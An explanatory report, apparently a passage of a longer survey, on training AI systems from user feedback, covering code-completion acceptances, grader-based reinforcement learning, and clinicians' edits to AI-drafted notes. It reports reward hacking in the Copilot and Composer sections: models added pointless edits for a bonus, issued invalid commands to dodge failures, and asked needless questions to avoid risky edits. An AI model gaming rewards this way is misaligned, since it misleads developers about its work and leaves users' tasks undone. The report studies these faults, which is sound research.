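To train JetBrains' filters, De Moor and colleagues label a completion positive if the user accepts it and negative if the user ignores it or presses Escape. But when they evaluate the filters, their cancel rate counts only Escape, mouse clicks and cursor movements, which they consider more likely to indicate frustration than typing past a suggestion.

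Merging dismissed and ignored suggestions suits JetBrains's purpose, which is to avoid computing and showing suggestions that nobody will use, because both waste the same amount of computing. But merging hides what annoys people. Suppose that users accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, dismiss 3 and ignore 67. If JetBrains made the same improvement as Copilot and dismissals fell by 22%, the merged count of negatives would fall from 70 to a little over 69, a change nobody would notice.

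### A grader in place of the user

Microsoft did not use its millions of users' acceptances as the reward in reinforcement learning. Instead, the new model writes eight responses to each recorded editing situation. Software gives a reward of 0 to any response that is malformed or stops working code from compiling. A general-purpose language model then grades the others on fourteen criteria, including whether the edit is correct, necessary and consistent with what the programmer has been doing. An edit that scores at least 0.8 out of 1 gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The grader uses separate instructions to decide whether it was appropriate to suggest no edit.

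The team used acceptances and dismissals at an earlier stage, to check the grader. They ran it on past suggestions with known outcomes and looked for any that it approved but users had rejected, or the reverse. A coding agent then revised the grader's instructions. After 24 rounds, the grader wrongly failed 8.4% fewer suggestions and wrongly passed 1.1% fewer, on the same examples the agent had used to revise it. Gong and colleagues caution that users' reactions are noisy, so no set of instructions could match them all.

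They also found, when choosing examples for supervised fine-tuning, that simple rules based on recorded outcomes let through poor edits and threw out good ones, so they used a language model to check each example. A grader has other advantages over Tab-key acceptances. It can compare eight responses to the same situation, whereas a user normally reacts to one, and it can detect that a function is missing its second half.

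But a model can also exploit flaws in a grader's instructions. The team once added a bonus for responses containing several edits, because they wanted Copilot to carry a change through to other parts of a file. Some of the resulting models earned the bonus with pointless edits such as trivial comments, so the team dropped it.

It is also uncertain whether the grader's scores reflect lasting usefulness. Gong and colleagues compared offline scores with live results for 20 versions of the model. Versions for which a language model predicted more acceptances relative to rejections tended to have fewer dismissals. They did not tend to have more retained text, and among the later versions the correlation was slightly negative. None of these correlations was significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but they do not support the idea that predicting acceptances also predicts what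 people keep.

Some faults did not show up in any of these measures. Two early versions passed the offline tests and had no significant declines in their live trials, yet Microsoft staff found that these versions made suggestions too often, duplicated code and put insertions in the wrong place. The team then wrote 19 test cases for such faults. Ordinary users must have encountered the same misplaced insertions during the trials, but their reactions were too rare or too varied to change the averages noticeably.

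### When an agent makes the whole change

An agent takes a request in words, such as "add a password field to the login page", then reads files, runs commands and edits the code. The user receives a finished change that may cover several files, and accepts or rejects it. This is closer to rating a chat answer than to accepting a line of code. If a change involves 20 independent decisions and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. Accepting or rejecting the whole change doesn't show which decisions were right.

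Cursor trains an agent called Composer on what users do after seeing its output. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, and can release an improved version every five hours. Before releasing each version, Cursor runs its own tests to check whether training has made anything worse. The responses are so noisy that each training step needs a large batch of them.

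In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% sooner, which may have contributed to both improvements. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long an edit must stay in place to count.

The two measures partly cover each other's gaps. An edit can stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has read it, and if nobody has read it, the user may complain once something breaks. Users can also explain what was wrong in a follow-up message, as they do when they complain in chat. If the user corrects parts of a large change by hand, the log can contain an edit pair for each part.

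Composer learned two ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. One was to deliberately issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded any example that contained an invalid command, so those examples never produced a negative reward. Cursor now counts them as failures.

The other way was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some of these questions were probably useful, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor saw this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

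Both tricks arise for the same reason that Tab sometimes shows no suggestion. If a failed attempt earns less than zero and some other action earns zero, a model scores higher by taking the other action whenever an attempt is likely to fail. This is the intended result for Tab, because the programmer can keep typing, but someone who has asked an agent to do a job still needs it done. After training on hearts, Meta's assistant had the opposite fault of asking fewer questions. How often a model asks for clarification can thus depend more on how its developer scores questions than on whether users need them.

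Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved than in a simulated test, because people who want their work done are less forgiving. Composer's tricks don't contradict this, but they exploited the rules for turning behaviour into rewards, and users' judgement played no part. More data of the same kind would have reinforced the tricks.

Most of Composer's feedback now arrives within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours at a time, which would make feedback rarer but "crisper", because users would judge a complete result. That would give them more to judge than a single line of dimmed text. But a longer task also contains more decisions, so a verdict on the result is weaker evidence about each one unless the developer also records which parts the user changed.

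## Why people change a draft, from analyses of real edits

An edit pair shows which words a user changed but not why. A developer who trains a model to reduce edit distance assumes that people change bad drafts more than good ones. Researchers who read edits one at a time, mostly in medical notes, found that this assumption is only loosely true.

### One note, three reactions

Suppose an AI scribe drafts a 100-word note after a consultation and writes "50 mg" of a steroid where the doctor said "5 mg". The doctor corrects the number and signs the note. A second doctor gets an accurate draft in paragraphs, but prefers bullet points and changes sixty words to get them. A third finds that the draft mixes up the patient and her husband, so he leaves it out of the record and writes his own note.

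| What the doctor does | Words changed | Edit distance divided by length | What was wrong with the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects a tenfold dose error | 1 | 0.01 | It could have harmed the patient |
| Turns paragraphs into bullet points | 60 | 0.60 | Nothing, apart from this doctor's taste |
| Writes a new note instead | No edit pair | None | It was not worth repairing |

Measured by edit distance, the dangerous draft was nearly perfect and the harmless one was poor. The data doesn't include the worst of the three drafts.

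Averaging the number of changed words over many notes doesn't show which model is better if the models make different kinds of mistakes. For example, model A might write in bullet points but get the dose wrong by a factor of ten in 5 notes out of 100, while model B never gets a dose wrong but writes paragraphs, which half of the doctors convert to bullet points. If correcting a dose changes one word and converting a note changes 60, doctors change an average of 0.05 words per note for model A and 30 for model B, so model A seems 600 times better.

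Thumbs ratings wouldn't have this problem, because a thumbs-down counts the same however many words the doctor would have changed. If every doctor with a complaint gave a thumbs-down, model A would get 5 and model B would get 50. The dangerous model would still look better, though by much less, and the developer couldn't tell the dose errors from the complaints about layout.

### What doctors change

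Real notes contain edits of both kinds. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 edited notes from the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used AI scribes from two companies. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 units, each containing one or more changes and the surrounding sentences, and labelled each unit by topic.

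Tests and procedures came up in 40% of the units, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. (A unit could have several labels.) Only 12% involved a change of terminology, such as "myalgia" for "pain", and 7% a change in politeness or in how certain the note sounded. Some important changes were tiny. In one example, a clinician made an instruction usable by changing the dose of an epilepsy drug from "one pump" to "500 mg".

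The labels describe the subject of an edit, not the reason for it, so they don't show whether most edits correct medical errors. An edit counts as being about a test whether it deletes the remark that a brain-wave test had not been done or corrects the name of a test the patient did have.

In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared an AI scribe's drafts with the final notes and concluded that clinicians mostly delete, merge and reframe what the scribe has written. The density of both everyday and medical terms fell between draft and final note, which suggested to them that the scribe writes too much.

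The two findings are compatible, because cutting three sentences about an old scan both shortens the note and counts as an edit about a test. But a developer might work on accuracy after reading only the first finding, or just make the drafts shorter after reading only the second.

### What doctors say about their edits

The Irvine researchers also asked clinicians why they edit drafts. For *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of a scribe made by Abridge for about 45 minutes each and showed them examples of common edits.

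Twenty-six of the 30 doctors said they edited to make notes more professional or quicker to read. Twenty-five wanted the detail their specialty expects, and the same number mentioned billing, legal protection or the strength of the evidence. Only 17 talked about correcting errors to keep the record accurate. These are counts of doctors who gave each reason, not of edits, but they suggest that doctors have plenty of reasons to change a draft that contains no mistakes.

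Some of those reasons come from outside the consultation. A neurosurgeon explained that insurers won't approve certain operations unless the note records enough weeks of physical therapy. An oncologist adds more detail about consent for billing than anyone would naturally say to a patient. These two doctors would have to add to the draft even if the scribe reported the conversation faithfully.

Other edits corrected serious mistakes. Some drafts recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own, or included a discussion of someone else's chemotherapy orders because a nurse had come into the room.

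The same change can also have different causes. Several clinicians complained that the scribe turned their "possibly" into a definite diagnosis. Others add doubt as a precaution. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, in case the diagnosis turned out differently. If a doctor inserts the word "likely", the developer can't tell from the edit whether the scribe misreported what the doctor said or the doctor was thinking about legal risk. A recording of the consultation might settle it, if the developer kept one.

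Most of the 30 interviewees had used the scribe in more than 50 consultations, so we can learn little from the interviews about people who tried it and gave up. Cho and colleagues found that a few clinicians hardly changed their drafts while others edited heavily, and attributed the difference partly to personal style and tolerance for risk. Edit distance therefore depends on the clinician as well as the quality of the draft.

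### Three distinctions

Jeong and colleagues wanted to know which of these edits a model could safely learn from. They examined notes that a deployed scribe drafted between 2023 and 2026 for 30,000 encounters in more than 50 specialties, looking only at the clinician's assessment and plan.

A single note may contain many unrelated changes, so the team split each edit pair into *atomic edits*, each covering everything the clinician changed for one reason. If a doctor replaces a diagnosis and then adjusts two later sentences to match, all three changes belong to one atomic edit. The language model GPT-4o split the pairs and described the clinician's apparent intention for each atomic edit. The team then grouped similar descriptions and drew three distinctions from these groups and earlier studies, including those from Irvine.

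- *Clinical or non-clinical.* A clinical edit changes the medical content, by correcting an error, adding something missing, cutting something inessential, making a term more specific or changing how certain a statement sounds. A non-clinical edit changes only the layout or style.
- *Grounded or ungrounded.* A grounded edit can be explained by the material that the model was given, and an ungrounded one can't. The distinction applies only to clinical edits.
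- *General or personal.* Most clinicians would make a general edit, whereas a personal one reflects local habit or individual taste. Jeong and colleagues call the general ones "global".

In the earlier example, correcting the steroid dose is a clinical edit that is grounded in the recording and general. Changing paragraphs to bullet points is non-clinical and probably personal. These labels don't depend on how many words the edit changes.

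The estimate that over 45% of edited notes contain at least one ungrounded edit combines an automatic tagger's results with a manual check. The tagger, a language model instructed to sort edits, flagged 57% of the notes. One author then reviewed 20 encounters and found that the tagger was right in 80% of them. Multiplying the two rates gives 45.6%. With only 20 cases, the true rate at which the tagger is right could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 92%, which would put the share of notes between 33% and 52%. The calculation also leaves out any ungrounded edits that the tagger missed, which would raise the share. The figure is rough, but ungrounded edits are clearly common in this product. The estimate can't be used to work out what share of individual edits are ungrounded.

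### Training with and without sorting

To test whether training on ungrounded edits does any harm, the team needed data they could share. No public collection of real clinicians' edits existed, so they created simulated edits using MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. Three small open models used a patient's earlier notes to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay. GPT-5.5, a much larger OpenAI model, then stood in for the clinician, revising each draft to match first the content and then the style of the summary that the patient's real clinician had written.

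The team fine-tuned each small model separately on two versions of its edited drafts, one that kept every edit and one that undid the edits the tagger had marked as ungrounded. They measured agreement with clinicians' summaries using MEDCON, which scores from 0 to 1 how well the medical terms in two texts match. For this test they removed any claims in the clinicians' summaries that the earlier notes didn't support, so that a model couldn't score by guessing them. A separate score, here also from 0 to 1, measured how accurately each summary reflected the notes. The table gives both scores for Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion.

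| Training data | Gemma, agreement | Gemma, accuracy | Qwen, agreement | Qwen, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.229 | 0.330 | 0.253 | 0.599 |
| All edits | 0.359 | 0.286 | 0.380 | 0.236 |
| Ungrounded edits removed | 0.355 | 0.541 | 0.371 | 0.580 |

Training on all the edits made Gemma and Qwen write more like clinicians but report the facts less accurately. Qwen's accuracy fell by more than half. The third model, Llama 3.1, showed the same pattern. When the ungrounded edits were removed, Gemma and Qwen kept nearly all of the gain in agreement with clinicians and lost little or no accuracy. Gemma became more accurate than it was before training.

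Nurse practitioners checked the result on ten hospital stays without knowing which model had written which summary. In eight, they judged the untrained model's summary better grounded than that of the model trained on all edits. The model trained without ungrounded edits did as well as the untrained one in six cases, better in three and worse in one. Ten cases are very few, but the nurse practitioners' judgments match the automatic scores.

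Accuracy also fell, on every measure and for all three models, when Jeong and colleagues trained the models on summaries that clinicians had written themselves rather than edited. Those summaries contained ungrounded details too, because clinicians at the bedside know things that never reach the notes.

A filter has to catch most of the ungrounded edits to help much. Removing a random half of them from Qwen's training data recovered only a third of the lost accuracy, and removing a random three quarters recovered a little over half. Agreement with the clinicians hardly changed however many were removed, so the ungrounded edits had contributed almost nothing useful.

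### How far to trust the experiment

GPT-5.5 simulated the clinician and added whatever the real summary contained, which lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305. Cho and colleagues found that real users of a scribe mostly cut text. Discharge summaries are a different kind of document, and Qwen's drafts were short, but few doctors would add 200 words to one by hand. The simulated logs therefore probably contain more additions than real ones, and more ungrounded details, which would exaggerate the harm from training on everything.

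Changes in certainty, however, made up only about 1% of the simulated changes to content, although the interviewed clinicians described them as routine. Nurse practitioners judged all 25 of the simulated edits they reviewed to be reasonable. This shows that a professional might make each of those edits, but it doesn't show that professionals would make as many as the simulation did.

Some edits may also have been counted as ungrounded only because MIMIC-III doesn't contain every record the hospital's staff could read.

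GPT-5.5 also did the sorting, which might have made its own edits unusually easy to sort. The team repeated the sorting with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which made the same decision as GPT-5.5 about whether to keep an edit in 82% to 83% of matched cases. Filtering still helped, but Qwen's accuracy recovered only to 0.463, compared with 0.580 when GPT-5.5 did the sorting.

The tagger was decent on two of the three distinctions. It agreed with experts on 75% of the clinical or non-clinical labels and 75% to 80% of the grounded or ungrounded ones. It agreed on only 13 of the 25 general or personal labels (52%), about as often as random guessing would. The experts also found this distinction hard, and all three gave the same label in only 64% of cases. Filtering out personal edits as well as ungrounded ones had mixed results. The nurse practitioners judged the resulting summaries better grounded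 than the untrained model's in five of the ten cases and worse in four.

Five of the six authors list Abridge as an affiliation, and the company would benefit if its customers' edits were good training data. The paper's main warning, that models trained on raw edits learn to make things up, does not make the product look good. Still, nobody outside the company can check the 45% estimate, because the 30,000 notes are private.

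### Professional writers

Medicine is unusual because edits can be checked against a record, and because doctors have legal and financial reasons to edit that most people don't. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, studied creative writing instead. They paid 18 writers, nearly all with or studying for a degree in creative writing, to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and other creative prose. Three models from 2024 had written the paragraphs, which averaged about 200 words. The writers made 8,035 edits and categorized each one.

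Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary explanation for 18% and clichés for 17%. The other three categories were purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense. Nearly all of these categories concern style, whereas the Irvine doctors mostly edited medical content, so what people change depends heavily on what the text is for.

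After editing each paragraph, the writers scored the original from 1 to 10. On average, they made more edits to paragraphs they scored lower, with 10.2 edits for a score of 2 and 2.4 for a score of 10. But the correlation between edit distance and score was only −0.31, so edit distance accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. It could help a developer compare thousands of similar drafts, but it is a poor guide to the quality of any one draft.

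This modest correlation may be too high or too low. The writers scored the originals after they had finished editing, so those who had rewritten a lot may have given lower scores because of the work, which would make the correlation look stronger. Chakrabarty and colleagues adjusted the scores for how strict each writer was but don't report adjusting the edit distances for how heavily each writer edits. If they made no such adjustment, differences in editing habits would hide part of the correlation.

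Writers differ in how heavily they edit. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, one averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the others 6.0 and 6.3. Since the drafts were the same, the extra edits reflect that writer's standards or habits, much as they did among translators.

Writers corrected less awkward wording and fewer clichés in better paragraphs, but they cut unnecessary explanation and added specific detail at much the same rate whatever the quality. The number of wording corrections might therefore reflect writers' opinion of a paragraph better than the total number of edits, although Chakrabarty and colleagues didn't test this.

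Other writers generally preferred the edited text. Twelve of the writers ranked versions of paragraphs they hadn't worked on, without knowing which had been edited. They put the version edited by a writer first 65% of the time and the untouched draft last 60% of the time. Versions edited by a language model ranked in between. This supports the basic assumption of preference learning that the edited text is better than the draft, even where the size of the edit is a poor measure of the improvement.

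Writers also add details that the model couldn't have drawn from the request. In a paragraph about regular dinners at a restaurant, one writer added that the narrator and her father had been going there since her mother died. This edit would be ungrounded by Jeong and colleagues' definition, because the request didn't mention a death. An invented family death would be a serious error in a discharge summary, but fiction needs invention, and a model that learned to add such details might write better stories. A filter for ungrounded edits therefore suits notes, emails and reports, but could remove some of the best material from a log of creative writing.

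Like the paid translation editors, these writers probably edited more thoroughly than ordinary users would, so the study is better evidence of what skilled readers dislike than of what most people would bother to change.

### Sorting edits by reason

Since edit distance mixes effort with disapproval, a developer might first sort the edits, as Jeong and colleagues do, and use each kind differently. Dose corrections could go into the training data, and conversions to bullet points could become a setting for the doctor who makes them. Ungrounded edits make bad training targets but show what information the model lacks. If doctors keep adding the same laboratory results, the company could connect the scribe to the laboratory system, just as an email assistant with access to Sam's calendar wouldn't have proposed Thursday.

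Sorting edits is most expensive when people do it. In the tests of the tagger, the experts needed 22.5 hours to label 25 edits three times each, or 18 minutes per judgement. That included considering two distinctions and writing comments, but even at a tenth of that time, one person would need about 3,000 hours to label a log of 100,000 edits. A language model is far cheaper, but it must be given everything the original model was given to decide whether an edit is grounded. The company must therefore keep the recording or the patient's notes along with the edit pair, which takes more storage and increases the privacy risk.

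People also disagree about the labels. Even after Guo and colleagues trained them together, the eight coders in the Irvine comparison of drafts and final notes reached a kappa of 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured the overlap between the passages different writers chose to edit and got 0.57 out of 1. The score fell to 0.23 when the category also had to match, so the writers often agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about what it was. For example, two writers called the same simile a cliché and a third called it unnecessary.

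A company with thousands of users can count how many different people make the same kind of change, which may separate general edits from personal ones better than asking a tagger to guess. Deleting the sentence "the patient was monitored" is a general preference, at least among cardiologists, if 80% of them do it, and a personal one if a single doctor does it fifty times. This only works where many people receive similar drafts, so it would be least reliable for rare specialties.

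### Weighting by seriousness

Another remedy is to weight each edit by the harm the uncorrected draft could have done. In the example of the two scribes, fixing model A's five dose errors changed 5 words, and fixing model B's layout changed 3,000. The developer would have to count each corrected dose as 600 ordinary words to make the models equal, and as more than 600 to prefer model B.

Someone has to choose that number using medical judgement, because the log doesn't contain it. Weighting whole categories would be simpler but crude, because edits in the same category can differ in importance. In the Irvine sample, medication edits included both corrected doses and drug names changed to the usual form, and these don't deserve the same weight.

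Large weights also make the results depend on rare events. If a model makes one tenfold dose error per 1,000 notes, a sample of 1,000 notes will contain no such error 37% of the time, and the model will look safe. The tagger's mistakes matter more as well. If the same 1,000 notes contain 500 harmless edits and the tagger mislabels 1% of them as dose errors, the developer will count five false dose errors for every real one, each weighted as 600 words. Someone would need to check the serious cases by hand, which is practical because there are few of them, but this would not catch dose errors that the doctor never noticed.

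### Asking briefly

The developer could also ask users why they made an edit. After each one, the scribe might show three buttons labeled "the draft was wrong", "I had information the scribe lacked" and "I prefer it this way". One click would give the reason that the tagger otherwise has to guess. It would also separate the two reasons for inserting "likely", which even a careful reader can't do from the edit alone. A simpler version would be a thumbs-down next to the edit, which would show whether the user disapproved of the draft, while the edit would show what they disapproved of.

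Asking people why they edited a draft adds the response burden that edits were supposed to avoid. If each question takes five seconds and a doctor signs 20 notes a day, asking about every note takes 100 seconds a day. Asking about one randomly chosen note in 20 takes five seconds a day, and 1,000 doctors would still provide up to 1,000 answers a day. That is too few to label every edit but enough to check how often the tagger is wrong.

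However, doctors in a hurry would probably skip these buttons, as most chat users skip the thumbs, so choosing the notes at random wouldn't prevent participation bias. Buttons can also suggest answers. A doctor who changed a sentence for legal reasons might click "the draft was wrong" because no option quite fits. Interviews avoid this. In theirs, Guo and colleagues learned about insurers' rules that no set of three buttons would have covered, but the 30 interviews took more than 22 hours of clinicians' time.

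Asking can also help with discarded drafts, whereas sorting and weighting only work when there is an edit. When the third doctor leaves the confused draft out of the record, asking one question right then might be the company's only chance to learn why.

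## Which users edit, and what an unedited draft means

Many people with access to an AI assistant never use it, so a log of edits is a biased sample. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* covers a network of emergency departments where 166 of 329 clinicians used an AI scribe between May 2024 and June 2025. The scribe drafted about 8% of all notes. Use can also vary with experience. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 9 of the 40 consultants with access to a scribe used it, compared with 11 of the 23 trainees, and the trainees produced three quarters of the notes. A model trained on edits from that department would learn mostly from its less experienced doctors.

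Participation bias also arises among people who use the assistant, because some accept or edit its output far more than others. As with chat ratings, collecting more data doesn't remove this bias.

### Some developers accept more than others

In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the suggestions that developers accepted with those they didn't. They analysed 66,239 suggestions shown to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months, all at one large technology company with its own code assistant. For each suggestion, they recorded more than 50 facts about the developer, the project, the suggestion and its setting.

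Accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with a high acceptance rate over the previous seven days. A suggestion's length, its similarity to the code above it and the time it took to generate made no notable difference to whether it was accepted.

Jiang and colleagues report the direction of each difference but not its size. They counted a difference only if it was statistically significant and had a Cliff's delta above 0.147. For a randomly chosen pair of one accepted and one rejected suggestion, Cliff's delta is the probability that the accepted one comes from the developer with the higher past rate, minus the probability that it comes from the one with the lower rate. Without ties, a delta of 0.147 means 57% against 43%, and the true difference could be anywhere above that.

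It is probably well above, because past acceptance was very useful for prediction. The team trained a small neural network on twelve of the facts, none of which described the suggestion itself, and tested it on the latest fifth of the log. It predicted 97.3% of the outcomes correctly. Always predicting a rejection would have been right about 90% of the time, since the team's figures imply that developers accepted only about a tenth of these suggestions. But the network was still right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

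Removing the developer's past acceptance rate lowered accuracy by 6.5 percentage points on the first test set and 3.9 on the second. Only the version of the code editor mattered more, probably because it indicates which version of the AI model the developer had. These results are surprisingly good for such coarse information, and it is unclear from the paper whether the seven-day rate excludes the suggestion the network is predicting. If the rate includes that suggestion, the reported accuracy is too high.

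Jiang and colleagues think satisfied developers come to trust the assistant and so accept more of its suggestions. Developers with high acceptance rates may also be less choosy, or write more of the routine code that a model can easily complete. We can't use the log to tell these explanations apart.

Differences between developers can be mistaken for differences between suggestions. Accepted suggestions came from developers with longer average waiting times, but the wait for an individual suggestion made no notable difference to whether it was accepted. Jiang and colleagues conclude that developers will wait for better code. Another possible explanation is that the developers who accept more work on projects where the assistant is slower.

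Suppose ten developers each see 1,000 suggestions. Two accept 40% of theirs and the other eight accept 5%. The two contribute 800 acceptances and the eight contribute 400, so a model fine-tuned on the accepted code gets two thirds of its examples from a fifth of the developers. If the two write web pages and the others write database software, the model will improve mostly at web pages. A model trained to predict acceptances can also do well just by identifying the developer from the code.

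Jiang and colleagues propose using their predictions to hide suggestions that developers would probably reject. This would interrupt developers less, but it would also worsen the imbalance, because those with low acceptance rates would see fewer suggestions and have fewer chances to accept one.

A company can reduce the problem by comparing only suggestions shown to the same developer, or by subtracting each developer's usual acceptance rate from the outcome. Kreutzer and colleagues made a similar adjustment for strict and generous raters of translations. Neither method helps much with a developer who accepts almost nothing, because there are few acceptances to compare with the rejections.

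### How much clinicians differ

Doctors vary at least as much in how heavily they edit. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 doctors at UC Davis Health who tried an AI scribe for two months in 2024. The lightest editor changed an average of 1.9% of the words in a note, and the heaviest changed 69.3%. The doctors used the scribe for between 10 and 809 notes each, so a few frequent users could dominate the log even if everyone edited at the same rate.

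Some of the variation in editing may come from the drafts, since a scribe may work better for some kinds of visit. The doctors also scored 356 drafts for safety, from 0 to 4, taking off points for bias and for information that the scribe had left out, wrongly included or invented. All 26 drafts for ear, nose and throat doctors got full marks, yet those doctors changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, where the median safety score was the same. The safety score doesn't measure style, which may be what the ear, nose and throat doctors were changing. Their editing figure also comes from just 21 notes by at most three people.

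A difference like this could mislead a company that tracks average edits. Suppose that the two medians are typical of each specialty and that ear, nose and throat notes grow from 10% to 30% of the total, with family practice making up the rest. The average share of words changed would rise from 10.9% to 16.1%, and the scribe would seem to have got much worse even though it hadn't changed.

At the University of California, Irvine, Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians by how they changed the number of everyday terms in each section of a draft. The 175 moderate editors removed about 17 terms per section on average, and the 28 heavy editors removed about 133. The number did not change for the remaining four. If everyone had received the same number of sections, the heavy editors would have made 56% of the removals, though they were only 14% of the clinicians.

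These differences did not clearly follow specialty. Surgeons removed somewhat more text than other doctors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The differences depended more on the part of the note. Clinicians varied widely in how they edited the patient's history but much less in how they edited the physical examination, which has a more fixed structure.

Pooling edits can also hide disagreement about what to change. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied words such as "likely" and "possible" in 62,811 sections of notes drafted by two companies' AI scribes. Clinicians' replacement wording was less certain overall than the draft in 3,440 sections and more certain in 2,516. A model trained on all of these edits would probably learn to express more doubt, even though many clinicians had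 edited drafts to express less.

The overall trend towards doubt is less clear than it looks, because the replacement wording was longer than the original. Zhou and colleagues' figures work out at 5.3 hedging terms per 100 words after editing, compared with 5.5 before. The average shift was nearly the same in primary and specialty care, but larger for one company's scribe than for the other's.

Specialty is therefore at best a rough guide to how someone edits. A developer correcting for editing habits would do better to look at each person's own editing history.

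### What an unedited draft can mean

Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes, and doctors left 143 of them (14.9%) exactly as the scribe wrote them. A draft may go unedited for at least five reasons, and identifying each one requires a different additional record.

| Why the draft is unchanged | Extra record that would help |
|---|---|
| The user approved of it | The user's answer when asked if anything needed changing |
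| The user noticed a flaw but thought it too small to fix | What the same user writes without a draft |
| The user was in a hurry | How long the draft was open |
| The user lacked the skill to see the flaw | An independent check for errors |
| The user never used the draft | Whether the user started from it, and sent or signed the result |

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), doctors reviewed the work of g-AMIE, an AI system that interviews patients, in simulated consultations. They accepted its messages to patients, with or without edits, in 93.3% of the scenarios. But in just 55% of the scenarios, they saw no clinically significant reason to edit the message. A log of acceptances alone would have made the system look much better than the doctors thought it was.

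Small flaws are harder to identify. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports that six of 50 AI drafts left something out. Six doctors had written notes by hand for the same cases, and 21 of those 36 notes left out the same item. This suggests that doctors often didn't think it worth including, though they could also have forgotten it. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, points out that omissions may be especially hard to notice, because the reader has to think of something that isn't on the page.

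The check of the 50 drafts also found an invented passage about a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in. A single passage can't show that inexperience was the cause, but it shows that a doctor can leave a serious error in a note without approving of it.

Missed errors may be common. *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, PcMED Project's summary of a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, reports that doctors who reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients missed an average of two thirds of the drafts with errors. Other reviewers have done much better. *For the record* cites research on notes made by speech recognition, in which human review reduced clinically significant errors by nearly nine tenths, from 63.6% to 7.8%.

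How much a developer can learn from an unedited draft depends heavily on this catch rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain an error, and users edit a fifth of the other 900 for reasons of taste, leaving 720 good drafts unedited. If they also leave two thirds of the faulty drafts unedited, about 67 of the 787 unedited drafts (8.5%) contain an error. That is barely lower than the 10% among all drafts, so the lack of an edit is almost no evidence of quality. If users instead catch 88% of the faulty drafts, only 12 of the 732 unedited drafts (1.6%) contain an error.

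An independent check could help the developer find the missed errors. Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, built one for replies to patients at Stanford. A language model reads the patient's message and the draft, along with up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them, and labels any errors. On 100 drafts, it found 58% of the specific errors a doctor had labelled, and only 44% of its own labels matched the doctor's. It did considerably worse without the past messages. A check like this is accurate enough to select which unedited drafts a person should review, but not to judge them by itself.

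A developer can detect haste by comparing how long a draft was open with how long it would take to read. In the hospital where trainees used the scribe most, the median draft was 168 words, which takes 42 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A doctor who signs such a draft after five seconds can't have read it properly, but a long time is harder to interpret.

A user can spend a long time checking a draft and still not edit it. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) warns that a draft that seems to need little editing doesn't necessarily reduce a clinician's work, since they may still have to verify what it says about the patient. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians wrote faster when they used a draft but took longer to read before acting, so the total time was about the same.

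Many drafts go unused. In the emergency network, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, but only 13,400, about three quarters, led to a signed AI-generated note. In the study of reply times, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of cases, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use of drafted replies in live trials.

An unused draft can distort the data in two opposite ways. If the log records only changes to the draft, the draft appears to have needed no editing. If the developer compares the draft with what the clinician sent, a reply written from scratch looks like a heavy edit. To avoid both errors, the developer needs to record whether the clinician started from the draft or from a blank page.

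### Weighting the edits

Even if the developer could identify every draft that users approved of, most edits would still come from people who edit often. Suppose a company sends the same email draft to 1,000 frequent editors and 1,000 rare editors, and 400 people in each group want a change. Of those 400, the frequent editors want the email to be shorter, and half of them edit it. The rare editors want it to be warmer, but only one in twenty edits it.

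| | Frequent editors | Rare editors |
|---|---|---|
| People who want a change | 400 | 400 |
| What they want | Shorter | Warmer |
| Number of edits | 200 | 20 |
| Edits per person in the group | 20% | 2% |
| Weight of each edit | 5 | 50 |
| Weighted total | 1,000 | 1,000 |

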